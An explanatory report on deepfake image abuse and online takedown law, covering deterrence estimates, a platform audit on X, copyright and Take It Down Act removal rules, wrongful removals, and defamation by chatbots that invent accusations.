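The deterrence model depends on the chance that a person who posts a deepfake will be penalized. No American agency publishes that figure, but the one conviction and two further arrests known by June 2026 allow a rough estimate. Website A's deepfake category alone had 10,941 contributors in the period that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. If those contributors were the only offenders in the world, three cases would mean a chance of about 1 in 3,600. At that chance, a man who values posting at $200 would be deterred only by a sanction that cost him more than $700,000.

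The estimate could be too high or too low. It leaves out prosecutions under state laws, and many of Website A's contributors live outside the United States. It also leaves out everyone who posts on other sites, which probably matters more.

An offender's chance of arrest is far higher in South Korea. Police there recorded about 1,200 sexual deepfake cases in 2024 and caught about 680 suspects, or 57 for every 100 cases. Even if only one offence in ten reached the police, the chance of arrest would be around 6 per cent. The chance of a criminal penalty is well below the chance of arrest, because about four-fifths of the suspects were teenagers and some were under 14, too young for a criminal conviction in South Korea.

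The South Korean figures show that police can identify many of these offenders when they try, which is easier when the offender is a classmate. They don't yet show that arrests reduce the number of deepfakes. Recorded cases rose from 180 in 2023 to 1,200 in 2024, but a national scandal in the summer of 2024 led many more victims to come forward, and parliament toughened the law soon afterwards. Under those conditions, offences could have fallen even though reports rose.

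### Failed, or never tried?

One reading of this evidence is that punishment doesn't deter image abuse. Forum users know about the law and carry on, sites reopen elsewhere, and Strahler continued after two sets of charges. Many people who fulfil requests on 4chan do so for free, so cutting off payments would not stop them either.

The other reading is that punishment has not really been tried. There are thousands of posters and only a handful of federal cases, so a rational offender would ignore the law. The music lawsuits suggest that people copy less, at least for some months, when they believe they might be sued, and that this fear fades if nobody they know is sued. On this view, activity on the forums rose in 2025 because posters had little reason to expect prosecution.

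The evidence fits the second reading better, but it does not show that more prosecutions would work. Record companies could collect file sharers' internet addresses automatically and then ask the provider for names. Investigators can't do that with an anonymous board or an encrypted chat, so raising the chance of punishment there would cost far more per offender. Punishment is more likely to deter teenagers who target people at their own school, although none of the forum research measures their behavior. They are easier to find, they have more to lose than an anonymous regular on 4chan, and a single well-known case at a nearby school might change how they see the risk.

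Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have released their data and code, so another team should soon be able to test the forums again by extending the series through the CFake seizure in June 2026 and Strahler's sentence in September. If posting on Website A continued unchanged after both events, it would be much harder to argue that the threat of punishment had failed only because it was empty.

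## Whether platforms remove material without the threat of liability

Platforms can take deepfakes down even if prosecution never deters the people who post them. Removal can replace liability only if platforms take images down even when they would lose nothing by ignoring the victim. If they act because they fear a lawsuit or a fine, quick removal depends on liability, though people who favour removal often present it as an alternative to holding anyone liable.

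Becker's deterrence inequality can be adapted to this question. A platform that considers only its own costs will remove a reported image when

p × f + r > c

where p is the chance of having to pay for ignoring the complaint, f is the amount, r is what the platform would lose in other ways by leaving the image up, such as advertisers or users, and c is the cost of handling the complaint and losing the post. If r is usually large, the law can leave p × f at zero and images will still come down.

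### Fifty fake nudes on X

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this on X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) by reporting the same images under two rules. (The lead author, Li Qiwei, also led the interviews with people who had reported images to platforms.) The team used AI to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked with facial-recognition software and reverse image searches that the faces matched nobody real. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts.

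The researchers then posed as the women and reported all 50 posts, using X's copyright form for five of the accounts and its form for non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules forbid, for the other five. The core message was nearly the same, except that the copyright reports claimed ownership of the photo and the nudity reports claimed to come from the person in it.

X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, the fastest in about 13, and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the other 25 images in three weeks and took no action against the accounts that had posted them, although its policy called for immediate and permanent suspension.

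The result is unlikely to be due to chance. The 50 results are not independent, because X handled the copyright reports in batches and removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other. But if each account counts as a single result, and X would have removed the posts of five accounts regardless of how they were reported, the chance that those five would be the copyright group is 1 in 252.

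Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the law. A copyright owner could sue X for ignoring a notice, while a woman in a fake nude had no comparable claim. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," Li said in an interview with the University of Michigan (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, suggests that X's own removal tool "may be just for show".

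But the two forms differed in other ways. The copyright form asked for a link to the original picture, so a moderator could compare the pictures. X allows nudity if everyone involved agreed to it, and the nudity form gave a moderator no easy way to check consent. The nudity form also required official identification. An invented woman has no genuine ID, so X may treat real victims better. However, X never asked for better proof in response to any of the 25 nudity reports. In a trial run before the study, X did ask for the missing information when the researchers sent a copyright notice that was too brief.

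The audit covered one company in 2024, before the Take It Down Act existed. Nobody appears to have repeated it since the removal duty began in May 2026. X now has an option to report content under the Act, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. If legal pressure explains the 2024 result, X should now remove images reported that way within 48 hours. Repeating the audit with another 50 fake nudes would be enough to test this.

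### Where the copyright threat fails

The threat of a copyright lawsuit is much less effective on smaller sites. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 54,000 copyright notices about intimate images, covering over 85 million web addresses. Some notices came from performers protecting their income. For the other notices, which include those about so-called revenge porn, Google removed more than half of the reported addresses from search results within 48 hours. The sites that hosted the images removed only about 5 per cent in that time, and the median image stayed up for more than 45 days.

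Most of the sites that appeared often in these non-commercial notices were small. Many sites that host such images are outside the United States, where an American copyright owner has little chance of enforcing a judgment. For such a site, p in the inequality is close to zero, though f may be large. Google and X have American offices and assets that a court can reach. The comparison between Google and the hosts is rough because some hosts may never have received the notice that went to Google.

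Copyright law also helps few victims of deepfakes, even on a platform that obeys it. Many victims do not own the copyright to the photograph that someone altered. Those who do must give their name and address in the complaint, and X emailed the complete complaint to the account that had posted the image, so a woman reporting an anonymous harasser would reveal her address to him. Li and colleagues add that a notice can draw attention to the images and encourage people to post them elsewhere.

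She would also have to find every copy. In another trial run, the X researchers reported one of two identical pictures on the same account, and X removed only the reported one.

### Three American rules

The audit compared two complaints about the same kind of image. American law similarly distinguishes between whole categories of harm, and false accusations are among those for which victims have the least protection.

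Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A year earlier, a New York court had held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A company that removed some bad posts was therefore at greater legal risk than one that removed none. Section 230 removed this disadvantage and also protected companies that removed objectionable material in good faith. Congress expected companies to remove more material voluntarily once doing so no longer increased their legal risk.

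*Zeran v. America Online* decided whether a company could be held liable for leaving up a harmful post it knew about. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts. He received death threats and, at one point, an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first advertisement after he complained, but others followed, and nobody identified the poster. Zeran sued AOL for acting too slowly, arguing that Section 230 did not protect a company once it had notice of a defamatory post.

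In 1997, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that AOL should be liable for defamatory posts once it had been notified of them. The court reasoned that AOL would have to investigate every complaint quickly and decide whether the statement was defamatory. It would be liable for leaving a statement up but not for removing it, so it would tend to remove whatever anyone complained about. People could then silence others just by sending complaints. This liability would also discourage companies from looking for bad posts, because finding more of them would expose the companies to more liability.

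The judges agreed with Li that a legal threat makes platforms remove material, but they refused to create one because they expected it to make platforms remove too much.

Section 230 does not cover intellectual property or federal crimes, so a copyright notice carries a threat of liability that a defamation complaint does not. Until the Take It Down Act, platforms were generally immune over intimate images too, although by 2024, 48 states had laws against the people who posted them. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a law New York passed in 2024 lets victims compel a website to remove an image, but only through a court order.

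| Complaint about | Main rule for platforms | What ignoring a valid complaint can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Safe harbour if the platform removes the material | The safe harbour, and then damages if a court finds the platform liable |
| Defamation | Immunity under Section 230 | Nothing |
| Intimate images, before May 2026 | Immunity under Section 230, in most cases | Usually nothing |
| Intimate images, since May 2026 | Duty to remove within 48 hours | A civil penalty, if the FTC brings a case |

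The 2025 Act gives platforms the incentive that worried the court in *Zeran*. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) explains that platforms face a penalty for leaving a reported image up, but not for removing a lawful one if they acted in good faith and it reasonably appeared to be non-consensual. Congress accepted this incentive for a narrow category of material. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, finds the spread of takedown procedures unsurprising. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), people had long used takedown notices for complaints unrelated to copyright because the notices got platforms' attention.

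### What happens when the threat goes away

A company that ignores copyright notices loses only a defence, so the notice procedure depends on copyright owners being able to win in court. The Supreme Court made that harder in *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026.

Sony and other record labels sent Cox, the internet provider, more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014 about subscribers sharing music. Cox allowed each subscriber 13 strikes, starting with polite requests to stop. In those two years, it closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills, according to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. The $1 billion verdict against Cox was almost $100,000 for each of about 10,000 works, or roughly $6,100 per notice.

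For decades, lower courts held a company liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court's new test requires intent, meaning that the company must have encouraged the infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither. The Congressional Research Service points out that the same test will make it harder to sue an AI company when its users infringe copyright.

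Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, because Cox couldn't tell from a notice about a household or a hospital who was infringing. But she warned that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because providers no longer have a reason to qualify for its protection.

According to Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*, Cox's lawyer agreed at the hearing that the safe harbour would no longer "do anything at all" if Cox won. When Justice Barrett asked why Cox would then keep sending its customers notices, he answered that Cox was a good corporate citizen.

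Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, reject the claim that the ruling made the statute obsolete. They argue that Congress created the safe harbours to protect companies while the courts worked out who was liable, not to define liability. This is a good defence of the Court's reading of the law, but it doesn't address Sotomayor's point about incentives.

Platforms that store users' files still face a greater risk of liability than Cox does. Even without intent, they can be liable for infringing directly or for profiting from infringement they could have stopped. Ochoa therefore expects them to keep removing material when they receive notices. Cotropia and Gibson are less sure of the risk, since a platform might now argue that even a notice about a specific file does not prove intent. If courts accepted that argument, X would have less reason to treat copyright reports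 as it did in 2024.

Copyright owners have already changed their behaviour. Record labels dropped their cases against Verizon and Altice within weeks, and film companies dropped theirs against two other providers. One of those two, RCN, says it is now defending the major labels' last such case, according to Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

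A judge in Seattle refused to let a Ukrainian hosting company use the *Cox* ruling to escape a $42 million judgment, according to Van der Sar in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*. The company had advertised "DMCA Ignored" services, and its website still tells customers that Ukraine is more tolerant of copyright breaches, so the judgment doesn't seem to have changed it much.

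There seem to be no published figures on whether internet providers now pass on fewer notices or close fewer accounts. Such figures would be a useful test of goodwill, because the ruling cut the expected penalty (p × f) almost to zero for these companies and left their other costs much the same. They would still be little guide to how platforms treat intimate images, because the Take It Down Act directly penalises the failure to remove an image, and a platform cannot avoid the penalty by showing that it never intended the harm. Congress could do the same for copyright by making the removal procedure compulsory, an option the Congressional Research Service mentions.

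### Removal without a legal threat

Platforms sometimes remove material that the law would let them keep. YouTube took down the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi. Meta backed StopNCII from its launch in 2021, when American law did not require the company to remove intimate images of adults. X temporarily blocked searches for Taylor Swift's name in January 2024, after sexual deepfakes of her spread on the platform.

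Business partners can put pressure on platforms too. MrDeepfakes closed, saying it had lost a service provider, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites an NBC report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its app store. Companies that sell advertising also have a reason to remove material their advertisers would not want to appear beside.

All of these pressures are part of r, and the X audit tested a case where r was close to zero. The fake nudes averaged eight views each in three weeks, so advertisers and journalists were unlikely to notice them. The audit therefore shows how X treated images that few people saw in 2024, but it can't show that X ignores its reputation.

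But most victims are in that position. A picture that 40 classmates have seen can ruin a girl's year without driving any advertisers away from the platform. The call from a senator's office got Snapchat to act in Aledo without the threat of liability, but few families can get a senator to help. On a site that exists to show deepfakes, r may even be negative, because the images attract visitors.

Voluntary schemes have a similar weakness, since some services adopted StopNCII's system only after Ofcom contacted them.

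Fast removal for an ordinary victim probably depends on a sanction, though the best evidence for this comes from one platform. A legislature can use the sanction only to enforce removal, without making platforms liable for what their users did. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform that removes every reported image on time owes no penalty, however many deepfakes its users post.

The penalty also makes platforms less careful about what they remove. Li told the University of Michigan that a law requiring fast removal "risks creating collateral damage". In the X audit, for example, all 25 copyright complaints that X acted on were false, because the women who claimed to own the pictures did not exist.

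## Lawful material removed by mistake or abuse, and how it is restored

X risked little by accepting those 25 false complaints. A platform that wrongly removes a post usually loses no more than one user's goodwill, far less than the damages or fine it could face for wrongly keeping one up.

Suppose a platform receives 100 complaints, 70 of them justified. Most complainants never sue, but a few win large sums, so ignoring a justified complaint costs the platform $500 on average. Removing a lawful post costs it $2 in lost goodwill, and checking a complaint properly costs $5 in staff time.

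| Policy | Cost to the platform | Lawful posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore every complaint | 70 × $500 = $35,000 | 0 |
| Check every complaint | 100 × $5 = $500 | 0 |
| Remove everything unread | 30 × $2 = $60 | 30 |

Removing everything unread is by far the cheapest policy for the platform. Checking would be cheaper only if each wrongful removal cost the platform more than about $17 ($500 divided by 30). But if each of the 30 users loses $50, the platform saves $440 by causing $1,500 of harm. If only four complaints in 100 were unjustified, checking would be cheaper only if each wrongful removal cost the platform more than $125.

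Companies describe their own behaviour similarly. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online companies and senders of copyright notices. Most of the companies said they remove material when they are unsure, and four removed everything they received a notice about. One company with a review board for borderline cases described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". Others were more willing to resist notices, especially sites that depend on a loyal community of users.

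### How many copyright notices are wrong

Urban and her co-authors also checked notices by hand. They started with 108 million requests from May to October 2013 in Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. Nearly all were requests for Google to remove links from its web search. They drew a random sample of 1,826 requests and, with a team of law students, compared the work named in each request with the page the request targeted.

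In 4.2 per cent of the sampled takedown requests, the targeted material clearly did not match the copyrighted work. One request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*. Another, meant to protect the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, targeted the 280th page of search results for "real estate agent". Across the whole archive, that share amounts to about 4.5 million requests. Urban and colleagues give a range of 2 to 7 million, but they used the margin of error for a share near 50 per cent. The usual formula for a share as small as 4.2 per cent gives roughly 3.5 to 5.5 million.

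A much larger share, 28.4 per cent, were of questionable validity. Some of these requests did not properly identify the original work or the alleged copy (15.4 per cent of the sample). Others targeted possible fair use, which is copying that American law allows without the owner's permission (7.3 per cent), or concerned something other than copyright (2.3 per cent).

Urban and colleagues say that these "questionable" requests need a human reviewer, not that they are all invalid. A remix may or may not be fair use, and a vague link may still lead to a pirated film. The peer-reviewed version, *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), reports a slightly higher questionable share of 31 per cent.

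Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, call the study propaganda. They point out that it examined requests to one search engine, which removes only links, yet recommended changing the law for every kind of service. They also doubt that the mismatched requests were all mistakes, since some web pages may have changed after the sender looked. They question whether the vague requests were too vague to act on, given that Google complied with 97.5 per cent of all requests.

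Their first objection is a good one, and Urban and colleagues also warn against generalising from the sample. The point about Google's compliance is weaker, because a company that removes links without checking would also have a very high compliance rate. Google helped pay for the research, though the researchers say it had no input into the methods or results. They also counted requests as valid if the page had since disappeared, which would tend to understate the error rate.

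A separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search is closer to reporting an intimate image, because individuals and small businesses sent most of them. In this sample, 70.2 per cent of requests raised questions, or 36.8 per cent without those from one European woman, who sent more than half of the total. She was in a dispute over modelling photographs of her, but most of her requests targeted written comments that she considered defamatory or threatening, which copyright law does not cover. She may well have had a real grievance, but she used the copyright form because it was a quick way to get something removed.

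### Billions of requests

The number of requests has grown greatly since 2013. By late November 2026, copyright owners had asked Google to remove 21.3 billion web addresses from its search results, about 5.3 billion of them in 2026, according to Van der Sar's *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*.

Google rejects very few of the addresses reported to it for copyright infringement. In 2025 it removed 54 per cent of them and blocked in advance another 35 per cent that were not in its index. Most of the rest were duplicates. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* puts the share that Google deliberately left alone at 3 per cent, or about 150 million addresses. Senders had targeted *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia entries and government websites. Google is good at spotting such errors when the site is well known, but that does little to protect an obscure blog. The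 largest sender, Link-Busters, has a good record because it concentrates on a small number of pirate libraries.

Other companies' acceptance rates vary widely. Bing accepted 99.71 per cent of the web addresses reported to it in the first half of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests*. That figure excludes requests that failed a preliminary check. Reddit rejected 30 per cent of the copyright notices it received in the same period, according to Van der Sar's *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*.

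These rates depend on how carefully a company checks requests and how accurate the senders are. If 4.2 per cent of requests to Bing were mismatched, as in the 2013 sample, rejecting 0.29 per cent of all requests would catch at most one in 14 of the mismatched ones. Only a new check by hand could show whether senders have become more accurate.

### Deliberate abuse

Some people send false notices on purpose. In 2003 students published internal emails from Diebold about flaws in its voting machines, and the company responded by sending copyright notices to the students' internet providers. A federal court held that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights and used the law "as a sword to suppress publication of embarrassing content".

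A later method is to copy a news article to a new blog, give the copy an earlier date, and claim that the original infringes the copy's copyright. In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, described more than 30,000 notices that appeared to use this trick. The reporter can usually prove who published first, but only after discovering that the article has vanished from search results.

False claims can also be a side effect of automation. In October 2026 a company that mass-uploads AI-generated videos to YouTube used its automated takedown tool to claim ownership of musician Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube removed the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. The company dropped the claim within minutes of a reporter's email, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content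 Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). *Transparency Report Update* (2026), from Automattic, which owns the blogging service WordPress.com, adds that people who exploit takedown procedures are increasingly using AI to do it.

Some people have forged court orders in defamation cases to get links removed from Google. Section 230 lets Google ignore a private complaint that a page is defamatory, but Google often removes a link if a court has ruled against the page's author. One New York jewellery seller won a genuine order against negative reviews, then copied the judge's signature onto new orders to get more reviews removed. In 2018 a federal court sentenced him to nine months in prison.

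### The weak penalty for false notices

Sending a false copyright notice carries far less risk. The perjury declaration covers only the complainant's authority to act for the owner, not the claim of infringement. Victims can sue for damages under section 512(f), but only if the sender knowingly misrepresented something important.

In *Rossi* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the sender of a takedown notice needs only an honest belief that the material infringes, even if a reasonable investigation would have shown otherwise. Stephanie Lenz tested this rule after Universal Music used a notice to remove her short video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. The same court agreed with her that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, but it again considered only what the owner actually believed, so a careless sender with a sincere belief is not liable. Her case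 lasted more than ten years and ended in a settlement.

The available damages also favor copyright owners, who can claim statutory damages, while the victim of a false notice recovers only what they can prove they lost, plus legal costs. If one in 10,000 victims sued and won $5,000, the expected cost of sending a false notice would be 50 cents. Large companies can make better use of the law. In 2019, YouTube sued a man for using false notices to extort money from video creators, and he settled for $25,000.

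Urban and colleagues would extend the perjury declaration to the claim of infringement itself, make it easier to win damages from people who send false notices, and raise the penalty.

### Getting material put back

Few people use the DMCA's counter-notice to get material restored. Only one of the companies and copyright owners whom Urban and colleagues asked received more than a handful a year. Reddit received 688 counter-notices in the first half of 2026 and found 221 valid. It restored 599 items, or about 0.2 per cent of the number it removed in that time.

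YouTube receives more challenges to removal requests. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, uploaders contested over 7 per cent of the requests sent through YouTube's public web form in the second half of 2023, and almost 10 per cent by 2025. The rate of attempted abuse was also ten times as high on that form as in the tools that YouTube offers only to selected copyright owners.

Some users don't contest a removal because they are afraid to. A user who sends a counter-notice may end up facing a company with far better lawyers, and the complainant learns the user's address. One company told Urban and colleagues about allegedly abusive former husbands who had sent copyright complaints about their ex-wives' pictures to find out where the women lived. A lawyer can file the counter-notice instead, as YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification* suggests, but that costs money. Search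 engines do not have to tell anyone when they remove a link, so most of the people behind those 21 billion web addresses may never have known there was anything to contest.

Slow restoration also does damage, which can be estimated from the same half-lives used to measure the value of quick removal. If interest in a new YouTube video fades at the usual rate while it is hidden, the video loses about two-thirds of its likely views during the minimum wait of ten business days. YouTube took down several of John McCain's campaign advertisements after copyright complaints in October 2008, only weeks before the election.

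Copyright owners complain that pirated material is too easy to restore. Madigan and Hartline point out that a user can get it restored with a single form, and the owner then has to file an expensive lawsuit or give up. One owner who had sent Google nearly 9,000 takedown notices in two years received seven counter-notices. Two corrected the owner's errors, and five came from Russian or Ukrainian piracy sites that knew the owner would never sue them there.

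Having an independent body settle disputes might serve both sides better. Erickson and Kretschmer describe a laboratory experiment by Fiala and Husovec in which companies removed too much material and creators rarely objected. When creators could take disputes to an outside body, the companies made fewer mistakes.

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users appeal moderation decisions first to the platform and then to an independent body outside the courts. Platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them in the first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Most of those decisions enforced the platforms' own rules, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so 30 per cent is not the error rate for removals in general.

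Outside appeal bodies overturn removals more often. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. When the centre could see the removed material, it disagreed with the platform 52 per cent of the time. But in 72 per cent of all cases the platform did not send the material, and the centre ruled for the user by default. Decisions took 65 days on average, and platforms do not have to follow them. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude from Facebook, which restored it in March.

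Even when a user wins a dispute, the platform may not follow the ruling. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, the dispute body where Eder and Russo work. User Rights found 84.4 per cent of platforms' decisions unjustified, though default rulings inflate that figure. TikTok handled the material as User Rights recommended in almost 90 per cent of cases, but Meta did so in only about 13 per cent.

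### The speech case against the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act does not give posters a counter-notice process or outside review, and it does not require platforms to tell them about a removal. Complainants do not have to swear to their good-faith belief that the image was posted without consent. The Act also has no equivalent of section 512(f) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a weak provision that makes people liable for knowing, material misrepresentations in copyright takedown notices.

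EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), another digital rights group, opposed these parts of the bill. They argued that small companies could not verify a complaint within the 48-hour limit and would delete whatever anyone reported, or use crude automatic filters. They also objected that the removal duty is broader than the crime, because the criminal provisions exempt pictures that are a matter of public concern and the removal provisions do not. A politician could therefore use a removal request against a newsworthy picture that nobody could be prosecuted for posting. President Trump gave critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

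Supporters reply that an intimate image is easier to judge than a copyright claim and is seldom worth restoring. A moderator can see at once whether a picture shows a naked person, whereas fair use can occupy a court for years. The second half of the reply can be put as a rule. If q is the chance that a complaint is justified, removal does less harm on average when

q > b / (a + b)

where a is the harm of leaving up a non-consensual image and b is the harm of deleting a lawful one. If a is 50 times b, a platform should remove the image even if there is only a 2 per cent chance that the complaint is justified. For an accusation of a crime, where suppressing a true report may do as much harm as leaving up a false one, the threshold is 50 per cent.

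These images are not always as easy to judge as claimed. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 229 removals under platforms' rules on nudity and sexual activity and overturned 48 per cent of them. Those disputes concerned the platforms' own rules and came from users who thought they would win, but they show that moderators make many mistakes even about nudity. Consent is even harder to judge. b is also not always small, since a museum or a sex educator can lose an account.

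The rule also treats the number of false complaints as fixed. If platforms remove everything that is reported, people who want to silence a performer or a political opponent will send more false complaints, and q will fall. A form for victims has to be open to everyone, and the experience with YouTube's public form suggests that such a form needs some protection against abuse.

However, copying the DMCA's counter-notice would be a mistake. A nude picture would go back up after two weeks unless the woman in it sued, and a poster in a country where she cannot sue could exploit this as the piracy sites do. Suspending the image until an independent reviewer has checked it would work better. The platform could tell the poster why and keep both sides' addresses private, and the law could penalise complainants who lie.

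Some platforms already offer more than the Act requires. In August 2026 YouTube gave uploaders four new grounds for disputing a claim that a video uses an AI copy of someone's likeness, according to *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026). The video stays blocked, but the uploader does not get a strike.

### When courts punish the wrong person

Wrongful punishments are much rarer than wrongful removals, if only because there have been only a handful of federal cases under the Act and billions of removal requests under copyright law. Defendants can also see the evidence, have a lawyer and appeal to a higher court, protections that no platform offers its users.

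It is less clear that courts make mistakes in a smaller share of cases. In 2014 Samuel Gross, a law professor at the University of Michigan, and three co-authors estimated that at least 4.1 per cent of people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent. That is close to the share of mismatched requests to Google. Nobody has an equally good estimate for lesser crimes. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, in which no jury tests the evidence.

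A mistaken conviction does far more damage than a mistaken removal and usually takes much longer to correct. Facebook could restore the Czech photographer's picture in full, though months late, but no court can give back time spent in prison. Even an accusation can do lasting harm. In 2021, prosecutors in Pennsylvania accused a woman of using deepfakes to discredit her daughter's cheerleading rivals. They later dropped that claim because they could not show that a video of one girl vaping was fake. A jury convicted the woman only of harassment, over anonymous messages, but news outlets around the world had already reported the deepfake story.

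The risk of convicting the wrong person is likely to grow if police pursue more anonymous posters, because the evidence is often an account or internet address that several people could have used. Holly Jacobs's former boyfriend said someone had hacked him, a defence that prosecutors will hear often and that will sometimes be true.

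## Defamation, and false statements made by chatbots

The cheerleading story began with a prosecutor's accusation, but a chatbot can produce an accusation that nobody has made. In March 2023 the law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT about a public figure he calls R.R. ChatGPT answered that R.R. had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and supported this with an invented Reuters quotation, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Can AI be sued for defamation?* (2024).

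Someone in R.R.'s position can turn to defamation law, which protects a person's reputation. The claimant has to show that the defendant communicated a damaging statement about the claimant to at least one other person. American law also requires fault. A private individual usually has to prove negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. English law generally requires no proof of fault, but the statement must have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm, and the claimant has only a year to sue.

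Money is a poor substitute for a correction. If an employer rejects a woman after reading a false claim that she is a thief, damages can replace the lost salary, but the employer will still think she is a thief, and the next one may too. A correction costs little and can change their minds. For *Libel Law and the Press* (1987), Bezanson, Cranberg and Soloski interviewed Americans who had sued for libel and found that most would have been satisfied with a correction, retraction or apology. Most of these plaintiffs lost in court, usually after years of litigation.

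### Damages, corrections and injunctions

Damages can cover a proven loss, such as a cancelled contract, and harm to reputation that has no obvious price. American courts can add punitive damages.

Many American states have retraction laws, which use the threat of damages to obtain a correction. In California, someone defamed by a newspaper or broadcaster has 20 days after learning of the statement to demand a correction. If the outlet runs a suitably prominent one within three weeks, the claimant can recover only provable financial losses. English law has a similar procedure called an offer of amends. A defendant who promptly offers a correction, an apology and compensation often pays a third to a half less than a court would otherwise award.

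An injunction orders the defendant to stop. English and American courts rarely grant one before trial in a defamation case, because the statement may turn out to be true. American courts disagree about whether an injunction issued after trial can forbid the defendant to repeat the statement. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2014 that a judge may order a defendant to delete a post that a court has found defamatory, but may not forbid the defendant to repeat it. California's highest court allowed such a ban in 2007. Under the Texas rule, a victim could get a web page deleted but might have no way to stop a chatbot, because a chatbot repeats a statement by generating it again.

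The Defamation Act 2013 further allows English courts to order a losing defendant to publish a summary of the judgment. They can also order a website's operator to remove the statement, even if the claimant sued only the author.

### The section 5 procedure

Section 5 of the same Act gives a website operator a defence if someone else posted the statement. If the victim does not know enough about the poster to sue, the operator keeps this defence only if it handles a notice of complaint correctly.

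The complainant must give a name and email address, say where the statement is, and explain what it means and why it is defamatory and wrong. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The operator forwards the complaint to the poster within 48 hours. If it has no means of contacting the poster, it must remove the statement in that time instead.
2. The poster has five days to reply.
3. If the poster agrees to removal or doesn't reply, the operator removes the statement within 48 hours.
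4. If the poster objects and gives the operator a name and postal address, the statement stays up. The operator has 48 hours to tell the complainant, and passes on the poster's details only with the poster's consent.

The 48-hour periods exclude weekends and bank holidays. If an anonymous poster ignores the complaint, the post therefore comes down after about nine days, plus any excluded days.

The operator never has to decide whether the accusation is true. A poster who stands by it and gives the operator their name can keep it online, although the complainant may then ask a court for the name and sue. The post stays up while the operator waits for a reply, which it would not under the American copyright procedure. This delay is reasonable for an accusation, since the poster may be a victim telling the truth.

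There seem to be no published figures on how often people use section 5. Operators do not have to follow it, and deleting the post at once is less work.

Going to court is much slower and more expensive. In 2008, Oxford University's media law programme compared defamation costs in several European jurisdictions. England and Wales were the most expensive, at up to four times the cost of Ireland, which came second. The comparison predates the 2013 Act. No British cost figures exist yet for AI cases, because no UK court had ruled on an AI defamation claim by November 2025, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025).

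### Each answer is a new statement

Section 5 does not help against a chatbot, because there is no poster for the company to contact. There may also be no post to delete. A language model builds each answer by predicting what text is likely to come next, so it can join a real name to a plausible crime even if no document has ever connected them. The process usually includes some randomness, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers.

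This makes a repair hard to check. If a false statement appears in a share s of answers, the chance that k test questions all miss it is

(1 − s)^k

Suppose ChatGPT falsely accuses a man of fraud in 2 per cent of its answers about him. If the company promises a fix but changes nothing, and he then asks 20 times, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of the answers will accuse him. He would have to ask about 150 times to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and the result would apply only to the wording he tested. If 10,000 other people asked the same question, about 200 of them would receive the false accusation.

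Under American law, each of those answers could be a separate publication with its own claim for damages, because each reaches a new reader. But the man cannot know who the readers are.

### Filters

The fastest repair is a filter, separate software that checks questions or answers and blocks some of them without changing the model.

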